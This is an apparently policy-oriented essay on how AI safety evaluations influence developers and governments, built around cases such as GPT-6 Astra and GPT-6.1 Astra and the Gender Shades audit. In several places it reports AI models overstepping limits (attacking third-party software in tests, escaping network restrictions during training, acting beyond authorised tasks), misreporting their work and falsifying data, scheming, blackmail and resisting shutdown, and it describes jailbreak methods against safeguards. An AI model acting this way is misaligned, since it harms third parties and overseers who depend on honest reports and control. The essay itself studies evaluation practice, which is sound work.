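*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists AISI's test as strong evidence that Astra is misaligned. The OpenAI system card that contains AISI's result also calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. As part of its evidence, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks, and its monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, points out that OpenAI's launch announcement presented Astra as far better behaved and left out the outside findings.

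Leicht's comparison with the rabbit-duck drawing fits the Astra test well, because readers can reasonably see almost all of the test's details as either worrying or not worrying.

| Detail | Worried reader | Unworried reader |
|---|---|---|
| The test was a simulation | Agents did the same thing for real in July | Astra may have treated it as a game |
| The filters were off | Filters can fail | The public doesn't get the model without them |
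| The instructions didn't mention the internet | People often give incomplete instructions | One extra sentence prevented most attacks |
| Astra often asked permission | It sometimes took an automated reply as a yes | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked at all |

Leicht hoped that propensity tests would reduce such disagreements, because critics couldn't object that testers had asked the model to misbehave. AISI ran a propensity test and found no sign that its instructions had encouraged the attacks. But readers who weren't worried could still object that the test was a simulation and that filters were missing.

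People who have already made up their minds also make mistakes that support their view. The LessWrong post describes another test, in which Apollo Research checked whether models would falsify data. It gives the rates as 0.17% for Astra and 0.36% for Sol, which makes Astra seem only a little better. But the system card gives Sol's result as 36 of 100 runs, or 36%. The post understated Sol's rate a hundredfold, which made Astra's improvement look much smaller than it was.

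Leicht's remedy is to end each evaluation with a recommendation. For Astra it might be: "Release it with monitoring of everything it does with tools, and don't let it use the internet unsupervised. The result is a worry about this model and also about the trend." Worried and unworried readers could both accept that, even if they disagree about why Astra attacked. Monitoring is worth having if the model is dangerous, and it is a tolerable burden if the model only looked dangerous because of the test.

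A recommendation won't always produce agreement. If AISI had advised against releasing Astra at all, readers who weren't worried would have attacked both the advice and the test, but they would have had to argue about something specific.

The British government came close to Leicht's proposal in December 2026, with two bodies sharing the work. AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, its most secure simulated company network, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI also gave many caveats. For instance, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

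The NCSC published advice alongside the result, which gave people who run networks steps to take and let AISI stick to testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the recommendations, which include disconnecting systems that don't need to be on the internet and fixing flaws within hours instead of days. The NCSC also warned readers not to take the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

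AISI reported that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* instead gave 5 hours and 18 minutes and $50, presumably from the fastest run. Evaluators who publish both a typical and a best result should expect the press to report the best one.

### What experiments show about officials and evidence

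No one has published a trial of different ways to brief officials on AI tests. Economists have studied how officials use research on other subjects, and their results are a reasonable guide to what might work.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,150 municipalities in total. In one, they asked municipal leaders to predict the effects of programmes for young children and let them pay to see the findings of real studies. The leaders were willing to pay, valued large studies more than small ones, and moved their predictions towards the findings.

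The other experiment measured what municipalities did. The researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a short session about sending reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap policy that other studies had found effective. More than a year later, they asked officials in each municipality whether it was sending such letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality was sending them by about 10 percentage points, from roughly a third.

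That is a large effect for one short meeting. The researchers chose whom to invite at random, so differences between keen and indifferent mayors don't explain it. But they relied on officials' own accounts of what their municipalities did, and reminder letters are about the easiest policy a mayor could adopt, because they bring in money and have no organised opponents. By contrast, a minister who delays a popular AI model would anger a company and perhaps an ally.

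In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 American cities. Each trial had tested a change to how the city communicated with residents, such as a reworded letter. The cities had helped to run the trials, so they knew the results and had good reason to trust them. Yet they later adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases.

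The strength of the evidence barely predicted which changes a city adopted. Whether the city had already been sending something similar before the trial mattered much more. Cities adopted 67% of changes to existing communications, but only 12% of new ones. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to inertia, since a reworded letter goes out again next year unless somebody stops it, while a new letter needs a budget and a person to send it. They didn't randomly assign which communications were new, so new ones may have been harder to keep up for other reasons too.

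AI evaluators have reason to attach their findings to something officials already do. The NCSC regularly issues security advice, and departments already have rules for buying software. A sentence added to either is more likely to last than a proposal for a new committee. Evaluators might also get more from a week learning how a department revises its rules than from another hundred test runs.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments with policymakers, development staff and researchers, many of them at workshops run by development banks. Participants estimated how well a programme worked, saw the results of a study and then revised their estimates. They tended to respond more to good news about a programme than to bad news, and took too little account of how uncertain a result was. However, they might be more careful with a real budget than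 with estimates in a workshop.

Officials who neglect uncertainty will treat 2 successes in 5 attempts much like 200 in 500. A footnote about confidence intervals won't correct this, so it would be better for evaluators to state the uncertainty in the finding itself: "The model broke in on two of five attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from one in twenty to more than four in five." Officials' stronger response to good news is harder to apply to AI evaluations, because good news about an aid programme means that it works. If officials hope that AI is safe, they may give too much weight to a reassuring test and too little to an alarming one.

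### Neutral testers and open campaigners

The UK government's decision to keep policy recommendations out of AISI's 2025 trends report has several advantages. A tester who doesn't campaign can work for ministers of any party, and companies have less reason to refuse it access. Opponents of regulation also find the results harder to dismiss. Officials may also get the results early. TRT Haber reports that AISI shared its Zero Energy findings with the Prime Minister before he warned about AI on 30 November.

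Leicht thinks evaluators should keep more distance from political campaigning. Some donors fund both private evaluators and the policy groups that lobby for compulsory evaluations, so a critic can say that the lobbyists are trying to create business for their friends. He cites Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety leader who helped draft California's SB 1047 bill and was also involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells AI evaluations. Hendrycks resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht believes the bill had already lost some support because of it. Leicht would prefer evaluators to sell technical services while government institutes and civil society groups decide which tests to commission.

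ControlAI takes the opposite approach, telling legislators directly that AI could cause human extinction and asking them to act. In 2025 it reported that it had briefed more than 70 British legislators, and by that December more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This shows that legislators will listen to a blunt message about extinction and sign on to it, which many people in the field had doubted. But signing a statement is easy for a legislator, and those who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many would have signed after a different kind of briefing, or after none.

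*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, by a ControlAI adviser, argues that evaluators' neutrality does harm. A search for the word "extinction" found no results on AISI's website and three in total on METR's and Apollo's. In the adviser's experience, people take this silence as confirmation that the situation isn't urgent. Evaluators may also stay silent to protect their access to models. The adviser reports that insiders have said privately that they could lose it if they criticised the companies in public.

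The adviser thinks that warnings from leading experts persuade legislators better than test results do, because the results come without context. But ControlAI also uses test results, citing Anthropic's finding that models would resort to blackmail in a simulated company and work by the research group Palisade on models that resisted being shut down. Legislators would have less reason to believe those findings if the people who ran the tests had been campaigning for a ban.

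Campaigners depend on neutral testers, but a public evaluator can stay out of arguments about whether to ban superintelligence and still say plainly that a result is serious and which technical precautions would help. AISI has been moving in this direction, and in October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that AI developers most urgently need to adopt. It probably shouldn't go as far as ControlAI. If AISI campaigned for a law that ministers opposed, they could cut its budget, and companies could reasonably refuse to let a political opponent test their models.

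### Whether to share reassuring results

Neutral testers and campaigners disagree most sharply over what to do with a result that makes AI look safer. A commenter on the ControlAI adviser's article argued that officials will one day wish they had taken AI more seriously and sooner. On this view, telling an official that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe doesn't help her, and it may be kinder to share mainly the information that makes people pay attention. The commenter conceded that this is not a solid basis for making decisions.

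Reporting only alarming results is dishonest, and it also makes each alarm less informative. Suppose 20% of new models are dangerous, and a test raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. If an evaluator runs one test and always reports the result, the chance that a model is dangerous after an alarm is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.16), or about 53%. Now suppose the evaluator runs five such tests and reports only an alarming one. If the tests are independent, a safe model will set off at least one alarm 67% of the time, and a dangerous model almost always will. The chance of danger after a reported alarm is then only about 27%, slightly above the 20% an official would have assumed without the report.

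An official who doesn't know about the unreported tests will still believe the 53% figure and may spend money on the wrong thing. If she finds out, she will discount every later warning, including the true ones, so the evaluator gains some attention now but risks being ignored when it matters most.

Reassuring results are also easy to misread. In December 2025, Computer Weekly ran the headline *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. This was accurate, but AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. The article also noted that none of the tested models had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, agents in AISI's own test attacked strangers on the internet. AISI's earlier statement was about older models, but a minister who remembered only that AI agents behaved well would have been out of date.

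Evaluators should therefore publish reassuring results with as much care as alarming ones, and state which models the results cover and when they need checking again. Apollo took similar care in reporting its data-falsification test. Astra's falsification rate was very low, but Apollo had only three days for its tests, and Astra often wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo said the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

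## Finding out whether developers changed what they did

After reporting a result, an evaluator needs to find out whether the developer acted on it. Public thanks are weak evidence, because a company can thank testers for a report it ignored. Even if the company fixes the fault, its own staff may have found it before the report.

### A scale of proof

Claims that an evaluation "had an impact" can mean at least six different things, and each needs its own evidence.

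| Step | What happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Received | The developer got the finding | A dated message and a receipt |
| 2. Acknowledged | The developer accepted the finding, or explained why it didn't | A written reply or an entry in the system card |
| 3. Fixed | The developer changed the model, its safeguards or the product | A description of the change, with a date |
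| 4. Retested | Someone repeated the test on the changed system | Results from before and after, ideally from the original testers |
| 5. Changed a release | The developer delayed, restricted or cancelled a launch | The launch plans from before and after the finding |
| 6. Wouldn't have happened otherwise | The developer acted because of the finding | Records of what the developer knew and planned before the finding arrived |

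A case can skip steps, since a company might delay a launch without ever fixing the fault. The last step can apply to a small repair as well as to a cancelled launch, and it is nearly always the hardest to show. Suppose testers tell a company on 3 March that its filter misses dangerous requests written in Welsh, and the company corrects the filter on 5 March. If its engineers had already scheduled that correction on 20 February, the report didn't cause it, even though the timing suggests it did.

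### Faults that companies repaired

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of faults that CAISI and AISI had found in their systems. The fastest repair was to ChatGPT Agent, where CAISI's testers had combined two flaws into a working attack. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of the report. The case is at step three because OpenAI doesn't mention a retest. The product was already on the market, so the findings couldn't have delayed its launch.

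There is also some evidence for step six. OpenAI tests the security of its own products but had evidently missed this attack, which took expertise in both ordinary hacking and AI agents to find. Somebody else would probably have found it eventually, but that person might have been a criminal.

From May to August 2025, AISI's testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by correcting the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or giving its filters more training. This case reaches step four because the testers kept attacking the improved versions. According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal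 jailbreak would have set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 during this period and doesn't report changing either launch. It gave the testers advantages that criminals don't have, such as access to its monitoring model's reasoning and protection from account bans. Criminals might never have found some of the faults the testers found, so the number of repairs probably overstates how much harm the work prevented.

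Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the filters that protect its Claude models. Government testers found that the filters were vulnerable to hidden instructions, coded language and harmful requests broken into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. But after one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards, because a patch would have left them open to similar attacks. Restructuring takes more work than patching, so it is better evidence that the company took the finding seriously. However, Anthropic doesn't say how long the repairs took, and it was still working on one reported jailbreak when it published the account.

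Measurements by the AI Security Institute (AISI) give some idea of whether such repairs together make models harder to jailbreak. Its trends report compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. AISI limited this claim to the models with the strongest safeguards and to certain kinds of malicious request, and warned that safeguards varied in quality between models. The UK government's press release made the result sound like progress across the industry.

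AISI didn't set out to compare named developers in that report, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement was due to its own work. A better comparison would cover companies that gave AISI deep access and companies that didn't, over the same six months. If jailbreaking became 40 times harder for the first group's models and only three times harder for the second's, AISI could reasonably claim some of the credit. But companies that invite testers in probably also spend more on safeguards, which could explain part of the difference.

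### Advice that companies took or refused

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived people at high rates in situations where deception was useful to it. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, either to the public or inside the company. In May 2025, Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and released a later version of the model.

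Anthropic never released the version that Apollo had warned about, so the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that it ignored the warning. Nor does the evidence show that the warning stopped a dangerous release, because companies test early versions expecting to replace them, and Anthropic said that its own staff had seen similar problems. Anthropic attributed much of the behaviour to the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions, and said that further training had largely fixed this. The case is at step three, and the main evidence that the fix worked is Anthropic's own tests. It would have reached step four if Apollo had tested the released version in the same way and published the result.

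The best published count of how much outside advice a developer followed concerns gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to learn what a malicious user could do. It asked outside experts, including METR, to review this method. The experts made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that they considered most urgent.

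OpenAI acted on 75% of the urgent recommendations and 20% of the others. This suggests it paid attention to the reviewers' priorities rather than just choosing whatever was easiest. Most of what it accepted led to clearer explanations, extra analysis or fuller reporting. It turned down a suggestion to test the models with better agent software, which might have shown them to be more capable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the launch in July to allow more safety tests, but he didn't say that outsiders had asked for this. The count is good evidence that the reviewers improved OpenAI's study of the risks, but it doesn't show that they affected the release.

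System cards from 2026 contain more outside findings but no comparable count. The GPT-6 Astra card includes AISI's finding on supply-chain attacks but doesn't describe any change OpenAI made in response. OpenAI says it tracks whether it has fixed the faults its private red-teamers report, but it doesn't publish the results. The card's dated list of revisions shows that on 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning that a model can pass these tests without being reliable in other settings, and removed a chart to reduce confusion. Outside critics may have prompted these changes, but OpenAI doesn't say in the list who or what did.

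The card also shows how useful it is for outsiders to repeat a test. The biosecurity group SecureBio measured how two OpenAI models with safeguards responded to the same kinds of biology request. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 99% of harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. The safeguards improved, though they also blocked more harmless requests from legitimate users. The results don't establish that OpenAI made the improvement because of SecureBio's earlier test.

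Similar gaps appear in the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that it changed which high-risk requests the model refuses after noticing that the model had become easier to jailbreak. OpenAI doesn't say in the quoted passage whose tests revealed this. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. OpenAI kept the model's biology rating at High but began preparing for a model that reaches Critical. Sequitur's result may have contributed to those preparations, or OpenAI may have planned them anyway.

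Sometimes a company responds to a result by pointing to what it has already done. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards and extra security checks for anyone wanting wider access. This reply is an acknowledgement (step two). AISI's result might have influenced those safeguards if AISI had shared it before the launch, but OpenAI didn't say that it did.

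### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Few companies have publicly given up a nearly finished model because of test results, so the case is clearly at step five, although the tests OpenAI cited were its own.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, according to The Irish Times. The model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra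 release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions.

Just weeks before OpenAI gave two faults as its reasons for withholding GPT-6.1, outside evaluators had reported versions of both in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. AISI found that Astra attacked third parties' software in simulations more often than earlier models did. Apollo found that after falsifying data, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or held back a correction.

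However, OpenAI already had these findings when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and it printed them in the system card. Its own tests had shown that GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but later showed that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. The outside findings were much the same for both decisions, which suggests that the internal results mattered more.

Any of several other changes could also have made OpenAI less willing to take a risk with a new model. On 20 September, another OpenAI model got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. It was also about to apologise to Australia because its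 models had got into government websites without permission in June. Altman had just joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development.

AISI probably hadn't tested GPT-6.1 Astra. The press reports about OpenAI's decision mention only internal tests, and the company announced it shortly after the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI.

AISI could still have influenced the decision indirectly. OpenAI's engineers knew that AISI had seen GPT-6 Astra go out of bounds, and this may have led them to test the next model harder for the same fault. That would be valuable, but outsiders couldn't distinguish it from an internal decision. OpenAI was also working on the problem itself, and before releasing GPT-6 Astra it had built tests of whether a model accepts a refusal of permission and reports its work honestly. To estimate AISI's contribution,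 outsiders would need to know which tests OpenAI added or changed after receiving AISI's results, and whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed those tests or the older ones.

OpenAI acknowledged the outside findings when it released GPT-6 Astra, so on the public evidence they are at step two. It would be wrong to say either that AISI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra or that it had no effect.

After deciding not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to train it further and use it as a basis for new GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). About seven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that this model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that led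 OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have reduced the fault to a level it considered acceptable, or it may have accepted more of it than before. Outsiders would need all three models' scores on the same tests to find out.

### Companies named in an audit and companies left out

None of these cases has a comparison group, though a study of face-analysis software comes closer. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that labels a face as male or female. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin.

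For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, about six months after the audit was published. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
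| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates had fallen most for the group on which the audit had found the worst results. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit hadn't named, had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the named companies before the audit. If the whole industry had been improving at the same rate, they should have done better too. This case reaches step four and offers better evidence for step six than any of the AI cases above.

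The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved from an even worse starting point. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't choose at random which companies to name, and Microsoft may simply have had better engineers than Kairos. The companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so they could have improved more on that kind than on others.

IBM's results show why the original testers should do the retest. After the audit, IBM tested its new version on a similar set of photographs that it had assembled itself, and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17% in their retest. Differences in the photographs and settings may account for much of the gap, but a reader with only IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

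Anyone could buy access to these products, so the auditors didn't need the companies' permission and could publish whatever they found. Fixing the fault also made the products better. But AI evaluators often need permission, and their recommendations may make a product less useful or delay it. The study therefore gives good reason to expect a public comparison to get companies to fix an embarrassing fault, but less reason to expect it to get them to give up a launch.

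The companies made a bigger change in June 2020, during the protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd. IBM left the general face-recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell such software to the police until a federal law regulated it. The audits gave critics evidence to cite, but two years had passed, and the protests were probably the more immediate cause.

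### Ranking companies on what they disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, tracks changes in AI developers' transparency. The researchers score developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose on topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the model.

| Round | Developers scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
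| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | About 40 |

The index itself caused part of the 21-point rise between the first two rounds. In 2024, the researchers asked developers to submit reports about their own practices, and each developer disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions. This is unusually direct evidence for step six, because the developers released the information at the researchers' request. But the researchers had also changed their method and added developers, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.

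In the third round, the average score fell most of the way back to its first-round level. Meta went from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM scored 95. The researchers had rewritten many of the questions and made them more demanding, so some of the fall came from the new questions and some from companies disclosing less. Researchers have to update an index's questions to keep it relevant, but they can't tell whether companies have changed unless they score at least some of them on both the old and new versions. AI evaluators have the same problem whenever they replace a test that has become too easy.

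The index measures disclosure, so a company could raise its score without making its models safer. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, published in November 2025 by Anka Reuel and colleagues, helps explain why companies disclose some things and not others. The researchers searched 186 reports that developers had issued with their models, and 183 evaluations published after release, for tests of social effects such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers' reporting was sparse and had declined in areas including bias and environmental impact, while outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly.

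The researchers also interviewed people who work for developers, and were told that companies often gave this kind of reporting low priority unless it helped sell a product or satisfied a regulator. People who agree to an interview may not be typical of their companies, and the study wasn't about dangerous capabilities. Still, the interviewees' explanation fits the evidence on face analysis, where the fault was bad for sales. It suggests that an evaluator should find out which customers care about a result, or which legal duty it relates to, before asking a company to act on it.

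### Why the public record is misleading

Companies choose which cases to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic released their accounts of working with AISI and CAISI on the same day, and both described faults they had found a way to address. Neither said how many faults the government testers had reported or how many were still unrepaired. Readers therefore can't calculate what share the companies acted on, although they can see that OpenAI acted on half of the recommendations for gpt-oss.

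The institutes' statements don't fill this gap. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a statement from NIST both refer readers to the companies' posts for details. The companies had praised the institutes in those posts, and all four organizations benefit if the public believes the arrangement works, so they had little reason to publish a failure. The improvements are probably still real, because it would be risky to claim a repair that a government body knows never happened.

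Confidentiality hides more failures than successes, because evaluators can usually mention a fault safely only after the company has fixed it. The most serious unfixed faults are therefore the least likely to become public.

Small repairs are also easier to see than large decisions. A patch has a date and a description, and somebody can test it. A company that drops a plan because it expects evaluators to object may leave no trace beyond a few private messages. The public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had scheduled its launch and confirmed abandoning it. If a company gives up on a model much earlier, outsiders may never learn that the model existed. This bias makes evaluators look less influential than they are, while the companies' choice of cases makes them look more influential, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

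### Keeping a log of recommendations and responses

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by recording every recommendation immediately, before anyone knows how the company will respond. The example below uses the invented case of the filter that missed requests in Welsh.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding and date sent | Filter misses dangerous requests in Welsh; sent 3 March |
| Severity | Medium |
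| Recommendation | Train the filter on Welsh and ten other less common languages |
| What the company already knew | It had noticed the fault in Welsh, but not in the other languages |
| Response and date | Accepted for Welsh on 4 March; refused for the others because of cost |
| Repair | Welsh corrected on 5 March |
| Retest | 2 of 50 requests got through on 12 March, down from 31 of 50 |
| Effect on release | None |

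The log should include recommendations that the company refuses or doesn't answer by a set deadline. Otherwise it would record only the evaluator's successes. The log should also note when a company was right to refuse. If a retest showed that the evaluator had made a mistake, that affects how much weight the evaluator's next warning deserves.

The entry on what the company already knew is the most useful for step six, but it is unreliable if the evaluator asks for it after sharing its findings, because a company embarrassed by a fault may say it had known all along. To prevent this, both sides can give a third party a dated list of the faults they have found before either sees the other's list.

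Suppose the company's list has 30 faults and the evaluator's has 12, with 4 on both. The 8 faults that only the evaluator found are its likely contribution, although the company might have found some of them later. The lists also give a rough estimate of how many faults neither side has found, using a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The company found 4 of the 12 faults on the evaluator's list, or a third. If the 30 on its own list are also a third of all faults, there are about 90 in total. The two lists together contain 38, which leaves about 52 that neither side has found. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to look in the same obvious places.

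An evaluator can also run a small experiment, using only minor faults because it should never delay reporting a serious one. Suppose it finds 40 minor faults, reports a randomly chosen 20 immediately and waits 30 days before reporting the rest. Just before sending the second batch, it tests all 40 again. If the company has fixed 15 of the reported faults and 6 of the unreported ones, it seems to fix about 30% of such faults without being told. The reports would then account for about 9 of the 15 repairs. With so few faults, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 repairs. A company that redesigns its safeguards, as Anthropic did, may also fix unreported faults along with reported ones, which would make the reports look less useful than they were.

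Effects on a launch are harder to measure this way because launches are rare. The evaluator can instead ask the company to write down its release plan before seeing the results, including the date, who will get access and which safeguards it will use. If the plan changes afterwards, the company can record its reasons and state whether the outside result was necessary, helpful or irrelevant to the change. The company may still flatter the evaluator or itself, but the written plan makes this harder.

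Most of the log would have to stay private, but once a year an evaluator could publish how many findings it had reported to each company, how many the company had accepted, fixed and refused, how many it had retested and how many launches had changed. These counts wouldn't help an attacker, and they would give readers the totals missing from the 2025 accounts. Companies with low rates might object, so the evaluator should get the right to publish when it negotiates access, before either side knows the counts.

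## Finding out whether governments changed what they did

Governments rarely let outsiders record what they knew and when. A policy also has more possible causes than a software fix, because ministers hear from companies, intelligence agencies, rival departments and newspapers as well as evaluators. To find out whether a test result changed a policy, an evaluator has to work backwards from the decision, which political scientists call process tracing.

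### Dates, rival causes and traces

A researcher tracing a decision first dates each step, because a result that reached officials after they had decided can't have influenced them. The date that matters is when they made up their minds, which may be weeks before anyone signs anything. She then lists every plausible cause and the evidence each would leave. She does this before looking for that evidence, so that she isn't tempted to treat whatever she finds as what she expected.

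Five causes are plausible for American AI policy in 2026.

| Possible cause | What it would leave behind |
|---|---|
| A public evaluator's result | A briefing from before the decision, officials who cite the result, or a rule that matches what the test measured |
| A company's own announcement or report | Meetings soon afterwards, or officials who name the model or the company |
| A real incident | A decision that comes after the incident and deals with that kind of failure |
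| Rivalry between agencies | New powers for one agency at another's expense, whatever the tests found |
| Competition with China | Controls on foreign access, or a wish to keep delays short for American companies |

An evaluation can't have changed what a government did if no official knew about it, so finding no sign that officials knew suggests it had no effect. Finding a briefing in the files proves little, because officials ignore much of what they receive. Nearly conclusive evidence, such as an email in which an official writes that she changed a draft because of the evaluation, is rare.

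Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a policy depended on a certain test. She expects a 60% chance of finding the test cited in the official papers if the policy did depend on it, and a 10% chance if it didn't. Finding a citation raises her estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.07), or 72%. Finding none lowers it to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.63), or 16%.

Now suppose most of the papers are classified, so the chance of a public citation is only 10% if evaluators had influence and 2% if they didn't. If she finds nothing, her estimate that they had influence falls only from 30% to 28%. Washington made many of its 2026 decisions in secret, so the lack of a public trace is weak evidence that evaluators had no influence on them.

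### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company let only selected organisations use it. That month AISI published its own test, in which it found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, which no earlier model had done. By early May, the Trump administration was reportedly considering compulsory review of new models, and Tom's Hardware said that reports named Mythos as the catalyst.

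President Trump signed a milder order on 2 June, after a postponement in May (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the main American electronic spying agency) and CISA (which protects civilian networks) 60 days to set up a testing system. They had to design a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models have reached that level.

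A developer can then choose to give the government up to 30 days with the model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public might wait longer, because the partners get the model first. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The final text rules out using this part of the order to create compulsory licences or permits.

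The best-supported cause of the order is Anthropic's own announcement. The order's testing rules cover hacking but not biology, which matches what was new about Mythos Preview. Anthropic later wrote that it had worked with officials on the approach behind the order for the ten weeks up to 30 June, so the work began around 21 April, soon after the announcement.

AISI's test also fits the order's timing and subject. It may have helped convince officials that Anthropic wasn't exaggerating, which would have mattered to people like David Sacks, who has accused the company of fear-mongering. But the order doesn't mention AISI, and American officials could get their information directly from Anthropic. AISI may have influenced the order, but no public document supports this.

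Dating each step rules out some well-known incidents as causes. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and the agents in AISI's test attacked strangers the same month, so neither event could have led to an order from 2 June.

Mythos Preview's abilities explain why there was an order, but not its details. The model was no less dangerous when officials cut the access period from 90 days to 30. That change fits the concerns of Sacks and other White House advisers, who warned that heavy testing could slow the release of new models. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* calls 30 days an improvement because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

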